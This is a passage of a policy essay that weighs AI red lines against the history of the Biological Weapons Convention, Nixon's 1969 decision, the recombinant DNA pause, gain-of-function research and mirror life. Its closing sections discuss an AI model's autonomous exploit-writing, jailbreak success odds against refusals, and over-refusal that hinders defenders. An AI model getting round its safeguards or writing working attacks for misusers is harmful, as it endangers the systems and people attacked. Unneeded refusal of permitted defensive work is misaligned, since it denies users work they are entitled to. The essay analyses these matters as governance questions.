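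The campaign would also consider red lines on what AI systems can do, whoever is using them, which again raises the problem of definition. One possible red line is a ban on systems that replicate themselves. Critics have objected that this would cover evolutionary algorithms, a long-established method in which a program copies and varies candidate solutions. The reply is that such a program is very different from an AI system that copies itself from machine to machine across the internet, and that a competent drafter could surely write a definition that separates the two.

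A ban on self-improvement is harder to design. AI companies already use AI to write code, evaluate models and help with training, and a ban on all of that would stop much ordinary work. A ban on *fully* autonomous self-improvement would be easy to evade, since a company could employ someone to approve whatever the system proposed. A rule could instead limit how well a system performs at long practical tasks, such as running a small business. That would be easier to measure, but it would also forbid a system many people would want to buy.

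### Whether the comparison misleads

David Manheim's *Biorisk is an Unhelpful Analogy for AI Risk* argues that the differences between the two risks are much more compelling than the similarities. Pathogens attack bodies, which have evolved defences over aeons and which scientists increasingly understand. AI could do harm through computer networks, governments, infrastructure or the economy, and few of these are known to be robust. Biology also has laboratory standards, official bodies that receive reports of disease, and a treaty against biological weapons. Manheim found almost nothing comparable for AI when he wrote the post.

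Much of this has little bearing on whether governments could forbid one part of AI. Manheim is comparing the risks from pathogens, including natural ones, with the risks from AI, and how many ways a technology can hurt people does not settle whether anyone can ban it. The institutions are missing partly because they take time to create, as they did in biology. He also describes breaches of the BWC as a few small and unsuccessful attempts in the past decades, which is true only if that period excludes the Soviet Union's programme.

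But he has identified a difference that matters if a ban fails. If someone breaks the BWC and releases a pathogen, doctors and health authorities can respond with vaccines and quarantine, which they have decades of practice using. If nothing similar exists for a dangerous AI system, the ban has to provide nearly all of the protection, so it would need to be stricter than the BWC. That is a more interesting conclusion than that the two cannot be compared.

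One reader, Steve, replied that differences matter only when they undermine the particular point an analogy is used to make. Manheim agreed that ideal reasoners would make this distinction, but said that in practice people do not. He accepted some specific comparisons, such as that countries will pursue AI, as they pursued biological weapons, because it seems powerful, without appreciating the danger if it escapes their control. But he strongly opposes the general claim that AI needs the same regulation as pathogens. His objection is hard to dispute, but the argument from dual use does not require that claim. It requires only that both fields are useful and both contain something that people might forbid.

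Klyman and Piliero think the analogy between AI and nuclear technology fails because nuclear technology has hard lines between peaceful and military use. A country can run power stations without enriching uranium to bomb grade or reprocessing plutonium, and it can promise other countries that it will do neither. But "no narrow capability or 'mode' separates peaceful and harmful AI systems", they write. A system that helps scientists create new drugs might also help a terrorist make a neurotoxin.

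If this is right, taking the dangerous part out of AI will be very difficult. Biology has the same problem, which the BWC got round with a rule about purpose. The lack of a separate mode makes AI less like nuclear technology and more like biology. Klyman and Piliero suggest the BWC as a possible model, but the features they recommend, such as tiers for laboratories of concern, are not in the treaty and sound more like laboratory safety rules.

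Klyman and Piliero mainly advise states that cannot contain a technology to agree on how to use it. They cite the 2015 pledge by Obama and Xi Jinping not to steal intellectual property through cyber operations, and an agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union that restrained dangerous manoeuvres at sea without limiting the ships. This approach is sensible if the worry is deliberate misuse, but it does little about the risk that a system will escape human control, since the system already exists by the time there is any behaviour to regulate. They also think that governments could limit who builds the most advanced models, because few countries make the chips, and that preventing misuse afterwards will be next to impossible. This seems to me a better argument for restricting development than for agreeing on norms of use.

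Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, answers critics of this kind. She reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and found that many use the comparison in ways that don't require the two technologies to be very similar. Some borrow concepts from nuclear strategy. A group led by Dan Hendrycks, for example, adapted mutual assured destruction into "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which states deter one another from seeking dominance through superintelligence by threatening to sabotage the infrastructure it requires. Other works use nuclear history to identify mistakes to avoid. The Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy, because it saw the plan as a way to preserve American dominance. An AI treaty that locked in one country's lead could fail for the same reason.

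Hatz also thinks history can widen the range of policies people are willing to discuss. Governments once seriously considered handing dangerous nuclear work to an international body, so a similar proposal for AI is harder to dismiss as absurd.

Her review is a limited defence of analogies. She selected works that set out to draw lessons from nuclear history, so most of their authors presumably thought there were lessons to draw, and counting how they used the comparison cannot show that their conclusions were correct. A proposal can also be worth discussing but unworkable. Still, her point about differences applies well to biology. An AI treaty that copied the BWC's rule about purpose would permit superintelligence, and it is useful to discover this before drafting one.

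### Opposite lessons from the same treaty

Campaigners for AI red lines cite the BWC as evidence that rivals can cooperate, since states negotiated it during the Cold War. Joy was similarly hopeful that the bans on biological and chemical weapons, followed by the abolition of nuclear weapons, could help build "a habit of relinquishing dangerous technologies".

Others see the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) as a warning. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) uses the BWC as a case study and notes that the treaty relies on states to report on themselves. The Soviet Union secretly developed biological weapons until defectors exposed the programme. The Carnegie Endowment describes the convention's staff and resources as meagre, and an NTI publication calls the lack of a verification mechanism its critical weakness. On this view, states could easily sign and then break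 an AI treaty that resembled the BWC.

These lessons are compatible, because one is about whether states will sign a treaty and the other is about whether they will keep it. But they make the BWC a weaker precedent for a strong treaty on AI. States may have been willing to sign the BWC partly because they would not be inspected. If so, we can infer little from their signing about whether they would let foreign inspectors into their data centres. Yet red-lines campaigners want roughly this kind of access. They ask for lines that others can verify, with robust enforcement, and they think an agency with the power to inspect AI companies would help a great deal.

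The weakness matters more the more harm a cheat could do. The BWC survived years of Soviet violations, and most of its parties kept treating biological weapons as forbidden. A treaty that nearly everyone obeyed might not be enough for people who fear losing control of superintelligence, because a single developer who broke it could endanger everyone else.

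## Were biological weapons given up because they were useless?

The argument that AI is too useful to restrain starts from the premise that biological weapons offered states little. The American decision to give them up in 1969 is a good test of that premise. The United States had a working programme, no treaty yet required it to stop, and it has since declassified many of the papers in which officials debated the weapons' value. Hardly any of those officials doubted that the weapons could kill, though few wanted to keep them.

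### The review

Richard Nixon's own defence secretary, Melvin Laird, asked that the National Security Council (NSC), where the president and his senior officials discuss defence policy, examine the chemical and biological programmes immediately. His request is the first of the declassified papers listed in the Office of the Historian's *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention*. Henry Kissinger, the national security adviser, commissioned a study, but Laird's department was late with its part and Kissinger had to extend the deadline to October. Meanwhile, the Soviet Union had proposed a ban on both kinds of weapon to the UN General Assembly, and Charles Yost, the American ambassador there, warned that his delegation would be in considerable difficulty if Washington had no settled position.

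In October the staff of the National Security Council summarised the study for officials preparing the president's decision. They described biological agents as highly toxic and fairly cheap, but unreliable and hard to control. Retaliating with them would be slow, because the United States would have to notice the attack, deliver a counterattack and then wait for the enemy's population to fall ill. In an all-out war with the Soviet Union, nuclear weapons would probably make them redundant. The staff concluded that lethal biological weapons had "no clearly defined military utility". They saw little more use for incapacitating agents, which make people ill but seldom kill them. Those might bring an advantage only if the United States struck first, against a poor country with no defences and no means of escalating.

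The staff set out several options, from keeping a full capability down to keeping only research for defence. A full capability would have required a larger programme, and the staff called the political damage from that unacceptable. Only the defensive research option would let the United States support Britain's draft treaty, which became the starting point for the BWC. Every agency favoured this option except the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who head the armed services.

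The staff mostly assessed what biological weapons would add to deterrence and retaliation, because the United States had already renounced the first use of lethal biological agents. Delay is a serious defect in a weapon meant for retaliation, but it matters much less to a government planning a secret attack. The staff did consider a secret attack on the United States. They thought it could kill a large part of the population, but did not think it would achieve any strategic military objective.

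### What the soldiers and the scientists said

*U.S. Chemical and Biological Warfare Policy* (Mauroni, 2014) reprints the minutes of two meetings at which officials discussed the options. At the first, on 30 October, Admiral Vannoy presented the Joint Chiefs' case. A Dr McRae said that the military would probably not choose biological weapons except in rare circumstances, because of the incubation period and because nobody could be certain how people would respond to infection. Kissinger then asked whether they were not easier to produce as an effective weapon than some of the alternatives. Vannoy agreed, and said they would be highly effective against a civilian population. These claims are compatible, because a weapon that takes days to cause illness can harm a city's population even if it acts too slowly to stop an advancing army.

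Kissinger kept asking why the United States would need biological weapons if it was going to use nuclear ones. Vannoy said it depended on how much destruction was wanted, and gave Western Europe as an example. Kissinger then asked how anyone could be sure that an epidemic there would not spread to Eastern Europe. Vannoy answered that the population could be prepared, which does not seem to have persuaded anyone. He also had a better argument, that a strict nuclear arms control agreement might one day leave the United States facing a strong Soviet biological arsenal with nothing to match it. This argument is strong only if nuclear weapons can substitute for biological ones, because then giving up both is riskier than giving up either alone.

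The full council met on 18 November. Nixon opened by calling it a difficult and unpleasant subject "about which we have little real knowledge". General Earle Wheeler, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, said the main value of the biological programme was deterrence. It was also cheap, at $7 million a year for agents and delivery systems (roughly $60 million today). The plant at Pine Bluff in Arkansas could start production in 30 days, but would take two or three years to reopen if it closed. He thought it would be a catastrophe if the country were attacked and could not respond, and said it was hard to verify what an enemy had. But he also said the American stockpile amounted to pounds, not tons, and later in the meeting he admitted that the Chiefs felt less strongly about biological weapons than about chemical ones. By then he was asking only for a minimal defensive research programme.

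Lee DuBridge, Nixon's science adviser, said the value of being able to retaliate with germs was unclear, since there might be two weeks of incubation and then another two weeks before the United States could respond. He did not know how an infection would spread or whether it would start an epidemic. "The whole issue is not clear from the scientific side", he told the council. Laird was much firmer, saying that biological weapons had no deterrent quality and that the country should renounce them while continuing immunisation and research.

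Mauroni, a former army chemical officer who thinks chemical and biological weapons had a useful place in Cold War strategy, does not accept the popular explanation that nuclear weapons made biological ones unnecessary, which he calls insufficient. He asks whether a president who could not reply in kind would automatically escalate to nuclear war if an enemy used germs against American troops. This is a fair question, and Wheeler raised a version of it when he warned that a nuclear response would risk further escalation. But the United States already had little ability to reply in kind. Vannoy had told the October meeting that it held no militarily significant quantity of lethal agents. Mauroni's objection is therefore an argument for building a larger arsenal, which not even Wheeler asked for at the council.

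### Evidence that the weapons worked

During the 1960s the American armed forces ran field trials in the Pacific to find out whether biological weapons would work outside the laboratory. *Biological warfare*, a review in Issues in Science and Technology of a book by Regis on the American programme, treats the trials as proof that the weapons could kill on a mass scale. If so, the government abandoned them for some reason other than failure.

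The public evidence is less solid than this suggests. The journalist David Hoffman asked Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, about the trials while looking into Nixon's decision. In an email to Meselson, *nixon decision of 1969*, Hoffman (2010) recalled Meselson telling him two years earlier that nobody had ever released a proper account of the trials, and that there were two versions of the results, only one of which described the trials as a success.

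The papers that went to the NSC briefly mention the tests. The agencies' joint study of 10 November, which Mauroni also reprints, gives uncertain control over the affected area as a reason against keeping lethal agents. A footnote adds that testing to date had indicated that control was possible except in a strategic attack, although the agents needed large safety zones. The Joint Chiefs had asked for changes to an earlier draft to balance the arguments better, and the footnote may have been one of them. Either way, readers of the study could see from the footnote that the weapons might be more controllable than the main text implied.

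Nixon gave the public a simpler reason when he announced the decision on 25 November. He said that biological weapons had "massive, unpredictable, and potentially uncontrollable consequences", and he raised the prospect of global epidemics. Issues in Science and Technology calls that prospect a red herring, because none of the agents in the American arsenal could pass from person to person. This is a strong objection to the talk of epidemics, but it does not refute everything Nixon said, because a non-contagious agent can still affect more people than its user intended. DuBridge's doubts about how infections would spread also suggest that at least one of Nixon's advisers took the danger seriously.

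The weapons could therefore probably have caused mass death, but they were arguably poor at the tasks the United States had in mind, which were to deter an attack and to answer one quickly. A successful field trial can show that a weapon would infect a great many people, but not that a president would ever have a reason to use it.

### Why chemical weapons survived

The same officials reviewed chemical weapons at the same meetings and decided to keep them, even though several of the reasons for giving up biological weapons applied to chemical weapons too. Both kinds of weapon were unpopular. The United States had renounced the first use of both lethal chemicals and lethal germs, and some officials argued that nuclear weapons were enough to deter a chemical attack. If having nuclear weapons had been a sufficient reason to give up biological weapons, it should have been sufficient for chemical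 weapons as well.

Chemical and biological weapons differed in what they could do on a battlefield. Nerve agents act very quickly, and an army that expects them has to fight in masks and heavy protective clothing. Wheeler wanted to be able to impose that burden on an enemy who had imposed it on American troops. The United States also had far more evidence of a Soviet chemical threat than of a biological one, including military exercises that combined chemical and nuclear weapons. The CIA had no information about Soviet biological plans, and the NSC staff knew of no country that considered biological weapons important to its security, although the Soviet Union was already making them in secret. The American chemical inventory was around 30,000 tons, so giving it up would have been a considerable change.

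Laird had a further reason to treat chemical and biological weapons differently. He complained to the council that people who opposed biological warfare went on to oppose chemical warfare, which he considered necessary for deterrence. The day before, he had told Kissinger that people could support biological research but nobody could support biological warfare. Renouncing biological weapons might therefore protect the chemical programme from opposition to biological warfare. *National Security Decision Memorandum 35*, which Kissinger signed to carry out Nixon's decision, dropped the joint term "chemical and biological warfare" and required officials to refer instead to a chemical warfare programme and a biological research programme. If this was meant to protect chemical weapons, it did not do so for long. Mauroni complains that Congress kept treating the two together, which severely hampered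 plans to modernise the chemical arsenal.

Nixon's announcement did not mention toxins, which are poisons made by living things, and officials disagreed about whether they counted as biological or chemical weapons. Mauroni notes that a navy captain had to explain to Kissinger what a toxin was. In December, Michael Guhin of the National Security Council staff advised Kissinger on the study he was about to order. A note to the council's *National Security Study Memorandum 85* records that Guhin thought the government should decide according to how useful toxins were as chemical weapons and whether stockpiling them contributed to national security.

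In February 1970, after members of Congress remarked that toxins had been left out, Nixon renounced them too. Toxins are not alive and cannot start an epidemic, so fear of contagion was no reason to give them up. But the toxin programme was small and produced toxins only for research, so the United States gave up little. It would also have been awkward to claim to have renounced germ warfare while keeping the right to make weapons from the poisons that germs produce.

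Politics probably mattered more in 1969 than the official assessments of military value suggest. The United States was being heavily criticised for using herbicides and tear gas in Vietnam, and Issues in Science and Technology considers the war another likely influence on the decision. The minutes show that Nixon took a close interest in how the announcement would look and wanted a positive statement presenting the decision as an example of the right leadership with national security in mind. He could get some credit by giving up a small programme that the defence secretary did not want. Nixon may still have been sincere, but a government facing less criticism might have left the programme alone.

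### A weapon that weaker states could afford

The other explanation is that biological weapons could help weaker states more than they helped the United States. In 1969 very few countries could build nuclear weapons, and the United States had spent enormous sums to stay ahead. A cheap alternative that could also kill huge numbers of people would let much poorer countries threaten it. On this view, the United States, as the leading power, had the most to lose if biological weapons spread, so it had good reason to stop developing them and to discourage other countries from doing so.

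This is close to Bill Joy's interpretation of the decision, which a review in Issues in Science and Technology finds plausible. The review suggests that defence planners feared a "poor man's atomic bomb" in the Third World, and that Nixon renounced biological weapons to tell other countries that such weapons had little military use and were not worth the effort. It calls that message misleading because the field trials had shown otherwise.

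Some remarks in the declassified papers fit this explanation. Everyone at the October meeting agreed that a country could acquire biological weapons before nuclear ones, and the NSC staff thought virtually any industrial nation could make the agents. Kissinger observed that attention from the top of government tends to raise a programme's priority, and he described the low interest in biological weapons as a form of tacit arms control. He seems to have thought that fewer people would want these weapons if the great powers drew less attention to them.

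But proliferation does not appear in the joint study's arguments for and against keeping the weapons, or in Kissinger's summary of them for the president. Officials may have thought the danger too obvious to write down, or preferred not to record it because a signal works better if nobody knows it is one. More likely, some of them had it in mind but nobody needed to argue it, because the decision was easy without it. *A Farewell to Germs* (Tucker, 2002) reexamined the decision after the anthrax letters of 2001, when Americans had become much more aware that small groups might use these weapons. It would be a mistake to assume that Nixon's officials were as worried about this as people were in 2002.

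If the message was deliberate, the belief that biological weapons are useless came partly from a government that wanted other countries to believe it, which weakens the case for using that belief to explain the ban. The belief could still be true, since DuBridge and McRae also expressed their doubts in private, where they had no foreign audience to mislead. That makes their doubts much better evidence of what the government thought than Nixon's public statement.

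### Useless or replaceable?

Judging by the documents, biological weapons were replaceable rather than useless. American officials thought the weapons could kill a great many people, and the Joint Chiefs at first wanted to keep them. But for almost any purpose the officials could think of, the United States already had something faster or more reliable. The danger of helping weaker states may well have been an additional reason to give the weapons up, but it is harder to find in the record.

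Whether biological weapons are replaceable depends on the country, though. For a state without nuclear weapons, they might be the only weapon of mass destruction it could afford. The American decision cannot explain why such states later joined the BWC. Some may have had no interest in the weapons, or thought that joining would constrain them little because nobody would inspect them. Having a replacement also doesn't guarantee that a state will give up its biological weapons. The Soviet Union had nuclear weapons, but it expanded its secret biological programme after signing the treaty.

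The first premise of the argument from usefulness should therefore be amended to say that the United States gave up biological weapons when they added little to the weapons it already had and were becoming politically damaging to keep. AI still differs in this respect if the systems a state would forgo add a lot to the ones it already has.

### What forgoing the next AI systems would cost

A comparison with the 1969 decision to give up biological weapons should ask what the next, more dangerous AI systems would add to the ones people already have, because nobody in 1969 asked what biology as a whole was worth.

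Estimates of AI's total value seldom show how much a state would lose by stopping at today's systems. Suppose Dario Amodei is right that AI stands to earn trillions of dollars a year. The state would give up rather little of that total if most of it would come from businesses gradually learning to use systems like today's, but a great deal if most of it depends on machines that can do the work of scientists.

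Time saved on a task can also be a poor guide to what people gain. Geoffrey Hinton's niece answers a health service's letters much faster with a chatbot, but this would do little for patients waiting for surgery if there were no more surgeons than before. Similarly, a more capable system might propose a hundred promising drugs in the time a laboratory now takes to find one, but the drugs would still have to go through clinical trials. Amodei's hope of a century's progress in a decade requires AI to speed up many of these slower steps as well. It might, but the gains already seen in writing letters or code are weak evidence that it will.

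The two cases differ more clearly in who would bear the loss. The American biological programme cost a few million dollars a year and had no customers. When Nixon closed it, the people with most to lose worked at a handful of government sites, and he suggested moving some of the research to the health department to keep the scientists happy. Companies and their investors expect to profit from the next generation of AI, so a government that forbade it would face far more determined opposition, even if the benefits to everyone else were modest.

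It is also harder to assume that other weapons could replace AI. Nuclear weapons might still deter a rival with more advanced AI from launching an open attack. They would not stop it from building a stronger economy or breaking into more computer networks, and few governments would threaten nuclear war over either. Vannoy feared that an agreement would give up too many weapons at once, including the nuclear deterrent. The problem is worse with AI, because a country could keep its nuclear weapons and still find its deterrent weakened. A sufficiently capable AI system might help a rival to find missile submarines or disrupt the communications that a nuclear force depends on. Whether any system could do this is speculative, but a defence ministry would want to know before promising to do without one.

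Nixon's officials could also find out more easily what they were giving up. They complained about how little they knew, but they had years of research and field trials to draw on, and scientists who could say roughly how long the weapons took to work. A government deciding whether to forgo the next AI systems would be judging something that does not exist yet. It could project from what each generation had added to the one before, but a system dangerous enough to be worth forbidding might not follow that trend.

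Finally, the United States could have reversed its decision. It kept its defensive research, and officials expected that producing the weapons again from scratch would take two or three years. A state that stopped short of the most dangerous AI would also keep its engineers, data centres and existing systems, so it could probably resume if the decision turned out to be a mistake. In 1969 a delay of two or three years was tolerable because nuclear weapons would protect the country in the meantime. For AI, the same delay might be harmless if rivals had stopped too, but very harmful if they had spent it building the systems the state had given up.

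## Can the dangerous part be given up and the benefits kept?

Civilian biologists lost nothing when the United States gave up biological weapons in 1969, so we can't learn from that decision whether people will give up part of a science they value. Biologists have faced that choice several times since. Each time, the general-purpose criterion would have allowed the research, but other people worried that an organism might escape or that someone might misuse the results. These cases are therefore more like AI than the weapons ban is.

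### The pause of 1974

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms, producing what they called recombinant DNA. Nobody knew whether organisms that carried it could cause disease. After scientists at a conference raised the danger in June 1973, the National Academy of Sciences turned to Paul Berg, a Stanford biochemist who had helped to invent the technique. His committee met at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in April 1974. According to the encyclopedia article *Asilomar Conference*, the committee recommended a temporary moratorium on the most dangerous experiments while a new advisory committee drafted guidelines and scientists discussed the hazards at an international conference.

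The committee's open letter appeared in *Science* on 26 July 1974. Many scientists protested, but the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* calls the moratorium the first in the history of science and describes it as "universally observed". Nobody inspected the laboratories, so strictly this means that nobody is known to have broken it. The claim is still plausible, because few laboratories could do the experiments and the letter came from leaders of the field, including James Watson and David Baltimore. A researcher who ignored them would probably have had trouble getting credit for the results.

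The pause lasted seven months. In February 1975 about 150 scientists and several lawyers met at Asilomar in California. They agreed that most of the work could resume with suitable containment, meaning secure laboratories for the riskier experiments and weakened organisms that would struggle to survive outside them. They ruled out a few experiments. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned these principles into guidelines for the research it funded, and it relaxed them over the following years as the feared accidents did not happen.

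The biologists gave up mostly time. The *Summary statement of the Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA molecules* (1975) notes that there had "as yet been no practical application of the new techniques", although it predicts that they would prove useful. Genentech, the first company to build a business on recombinant DNA, was not founded until 1976, so hardly any investors had money at stake during the pause. If Berg had written his letter ten years later, when patients were already injecting recombinant insulin, he would have been asking biologists to give up much more.

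The organisers of Asilomar kept deliberate misuse off the agenda. Containment is a sensible precaution against accidents, but it does not stop a reader from using a published experiment to make a weapon. Fear of such misuse became much more prominent in 2011.

### Gain-of-function research

The disputed kind of gain-of-function research makes a pathogen more dangerous, usually by helping it spread or cause worse disease. In 2011 two groups, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, produced strains of H5N1 bird flu that could pass through the air between ferrets. The natural virus had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spread between people. The researchers wanted to know whether it could evolve to spread more easily, and which mutations health officials should watch for.

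An American advisory board asked the journals *Nature* and *Science* to leave out the methods. In January 2012, 39 flu researchers announced that they would stop such experiments for 60 days so that governments could discuss them. The pause lasted a year, during which the board reversed its advice and both journals published the papers, including the results that had worried people. The researchers ended the pause in January 2013, saying that several governments had by then reviewed their safety rules.

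The next pause came from the government. In the summer of 2014 American federal laboratories admitted to lapses, including the possible exposure of staff to live anthrax and the discovery of forgotten vials of smallpox. In October the White House stopped new funding for experiments likely to make the influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous, and asked researchers with other sources of money to stop voluntarily. The NIH soon exempted some projects, partly because the pause had interrupted work needed to develop treatments for MERS. The pause ended in December 2017, when the health department adopted a procedure for reviewing such projects before funding them. Only a handful of projects ever went through that review, which critics took as a sign that officials were defining the category too narrowly.

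The argument became more bitter after Covid, because some people suspect that the virus came from a laboratory. In May 2024 the White House published a policy that covered many more pathogens and made research institutions share the work of identifying risky projects. On 5 May 2025, the day before it was due to take effect, Donald Trump signed an executive order that gave the White House science office 120 days to revise or replace it. The order also cut off federal money for dangerous gain-of-function research in China, Iran and countries with inadequate oversight, and suspended funding for such research at home until the new policy was ready. That summer the NIH suspended dozens of projects, some of them on tuberculosis, and scientists complained that officials were stopping ordinary research on disease. The deadline passed in September 2025 without a new policy.

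Part of the trouble is that the term "gain of function" covers more than the experiments people want to stop. Bacteria that make insulin have gained a function, and so have the flu strains that vaccine makers adapt to grow quickly. A rule therefore has to define the dangerous experiments by their likely results, but biologists often do an experiment because they can't predict the result.

People also disagree about how much would be lost under a ban. Supporters of the experiments say they help health officials spot dangerous strains early and prepare vaccines. Critics such as the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch have argued that biologists could answer most of the same questions with safer methods. If the critics are right, biologists could give up the dangerous experiments and lose little, but those who would have to give them up tend to think the experiments are worth doing.

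### Mirror life

Many molecules in living things can exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands, and life on Earth uses mostly one form of each. A mirror bacterium, which nobody has yet made, would consist of the opposite forms. In December 2024 a group of prominent scientists argued in *Science* against creating one, and published a 299-page technical report in support. The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* explains that immune systems often cannot recognise mirror-image molecules, so a sufficiently robust mirror bacterium might thrive outside the laboratory. Several of the scientists had once considered making a mirror organism a long-term goal, but changed their minds because of their own analysis.

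The warning about mirror bacteria came from 38 scientists, according to CNRS Le journal's *Alerte à la biologie miroir*. They asked funders not to support any project that aims to create a mirror bacterium unless compelling evidence emerges that it would be safe. They did not ask anyone to stop making mirror molecules, which last longer in the body than ordinary ones and could make good drugs.

Most of the reception has been favourable. In March 2026 the UN Scientific Advisory Board published a brief saying that international guardrails should be in place well before mirror life becomes possible. Cara (2026), in *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?*, found scientists pushing to ban the research or at least restrict it heavily. The Russian-language news site KZ24 reports that the research organisation RAND proposed a strategy in July to prevent anyone from creating mirror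 life, and that specialists met in Singapore on 28 September to discuss the subject. The danger is still a prediction, since nobody has observed a mirror organism, and KZ24 also reports a doubt from British scientific advisers. They noted that a mirror bacterium's structure might help it evade immunity but also make it worse at infecting ordinary cells.

The restraint has held for nearly two years, but this is a weak test. The scientists estimated in 2024 that the capability was at least a decade away, and it is easy to promise not to do something that nobody can do yet. Still, this may be the best time to ask for the promise, because no company depends on mirror bacteria and no government has a programme to defend.

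Even so, Tom Ireland writes in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (2026) that preventing mirror life is proving harder than one might think. He quotes the synthetic biologist John Glass as saying that "pretty much everyone agrees" that creating it is a very bad idea. The harder question is how close researchers may come to creating it. A mirror ribosome, for example, which is a molecular machine for making mirror proteins, could make mirror drugs much easier to produce, but it would also be a large step towards a living mirror cell. Banning only the cell would leave researchers free to complete almost every step towards it, while banning the ribosome as well would deprive patients of some of the benefit.

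### What made a line possible

The recombinant-DNA pause and the call against mirror life each concerned experiments that biologists could identify. Berg's committee could tell its colleagues which ones to put off, so laboratory directors could tell whether its letter applied to them. Gain-of-function research also involved few laboratories and mostly public money, yet the dispute over it has lasted some fifteen years and produced several definitions. This suggests that having few laboratories isn't enough if people can't agree on what those laboratories should stop doing.

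Public funding matters instead because it let governments act quickly without passing a law. In 2014, the White House paused gain-of-function experiments by declining to fund them, but it could only ask privately funded researchers to cooperate. A single source of funding therefore makes it easier to enforce a limit on research, but does not help anyone decide what the limit should be.

The benefits lost were also small, or at least seemed so to the people who gave them up. Recombinant DNA turned out to be enormously valuable, but biologists were willing to stop work on it because they expected to start again soon. If Berg had proposed giving it up for good, he would probably have failed to persuade them. Scientists are prepared to wait indefinitely to make mirror life, but they expect to get most of the medical benefit from mirror molecules without making the organism.

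These cases are too few to support a strong conclusion, particularly since no determined opponent stood to gain much from any of the pauses. An American laboratory that put off its experiments in 1974 risked losing a discovery to a rival, which matters to scientists but does not endanger a country.

### Looking for the same line in AI

AI resembles biology most closely in how few laboratories are involved. Only a handful of companies can train frontier systems, so an agreement would have few parties, at least to begin with. But these companies are private and would not have to stop if a government withdrew its grants. To stop them, a government would need to legislate or restrict something they depend on, such as chips.

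It is harder to name the experiment that an AI ban would cover. The obvious candidate is a training run that uses more than a certain amount of computation, since this is a definite event that a company has to plan and pay for. The European Union's AI Act already presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations. The Act imposes extra duties above this threshold and does not forbid the training, but a ban could use a similar number.

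A numerical limit on training computation would be much clearer than "gain of function", but it wouldn't directly measure how dangerous a system is. Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation. If the amount required fell by half every year, a company that stayed just below a fixed limit could, after five years, train a system that would have needed 32 times the limit at the start. Someone would have to keep lowering the limit, and each reduction would forbid training that had been legal and useful the year before.

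Defining the line by ability avoids this problem, but it requires someone to predict what a training run will produce, and a similar need for prediction troubled the gain-of-function rules. Supporters of the superintelligence statement are in roughly the same position as the mirror-life scientists, asking people not to build something that doesn't yet exist. But the AI systems just below any likely line are already products with customers, whereas the steps towards a mirror cell mostly interest specialists.

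### GPT-6 Astra

A company can also build a dangerous system and then withhold some of its capabilities. OpenAI tried this with GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model released in September 2026. Two days before the release, OpenAI said in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model was its first to reach its "Critical" level in cybersecurity. A model reaches this level if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected, important systems and write working attacks on them without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a goal.

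OpenAI had good evidence for this. In tests led by experts, Astra found new flaws in a hardened web browser and combined them into an attack that took control of the underlying computer. On a set of 20 recent and serious vulnerabilities, it did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous flagship, and in the process found two previously unknown flaws.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra but restricted certain requests. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that a limited set of organisations would get the model first, and paying ChatGPT customers in the following days. The public version reviews code for security problems and writes patches, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026), but it refuses to write a proof-of-concept exploit, a working demonstration that an attacker could use a flaw.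 At first, only a small group of testers could use the model for advanced work. OpenAI promised to extend access to more defenders later through Daybreak, its programme for security professionals.

This division does not cleanly separate defence from attack, because finding a flaw is the difficult part of both. A person who asks the public version to repair a program learns where the flaw was and may be able to attack unrepaired copies. The restriction also hinders defenders, who often need an exploit to show that a flaw is real and urgent. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) had already reported that many defenders were running into high refusal rates, and OpenAI admitted that Astra's safeguards would cause more friction than it wanted.

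A model's refusals can also be bypassed. OpenAI tested Astra with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards, and it refused 91.5% of the requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If an attacker made ten attempts and each had an independent 8.5% chance of success, the chance that at least one would work is 1 − 0.915<sup>10</sup>, or about 59%. Real attempts are not independent, but the calculation shows that even a high refusal rate is weak protection against someone who can keep trying. This is why OpenAI needs its other defences, which include classifiers that check for misuse and stricter treatment of suspicious accounts.

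OpenAI loosened its strictest limits within about two months, moving from a few testers to plans for a much larger group of approved users. On 5 November it announced GPT-6 Cyber, a specialised model that it says outperforms Astra on most cyber tasks even when Astra does not refuse. The Insider's *OpenAI выпустила ИИ-модель для кибербезопасности GPT-6 Cyber* reports that this model is also rated Critical. It adds that OpenAI planned to offer the model first to selected customers of Daybreak Red, the programme's tier for authorised security testing, and to all of them within weeks. OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* describes giving its cyber models to NATO, the European Union's cybersecurity agency and several national agencies.

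This may have been the right decision. European agencies used models from OpenAI and others to review 27 software projects. Maintainers assessed 88 potential issues and confirmed 95% of them as genuine flaws, which can now be fixed. OpenAI also has a commercial reason to widen access, since Fortune (2026) reports that the company sees sales to defenders as a critical source of revenue. Berg's committee had no commercial reason to end its pause.

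### Dangerous biology and chemistry

AI companies draw a different line around biological and chemical weapons. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it could not rule out that the model would help someone with a basic technical background make such a weapon, so it added classifiers that block a narrow range of weapons-related material. Two months later OpenAI took a similar precaution with its ChatGPT agent, also without firm proof that the system could give such help. The models' system cards, the safety reports published with each release, describe much the same combination of refusals and automatic monitoring. Both companies kept the option of exempting researchers they had vetted.

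OpenAI has since made refusals depend more on the user. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) explains that Astra refuses a broader range of dual-use requests from users the company has flagged as potentially high risk. This lets a company be less strict with everyone else, but only if it can tell who is dangerous, and a careful attacker may look like a chemistry student.

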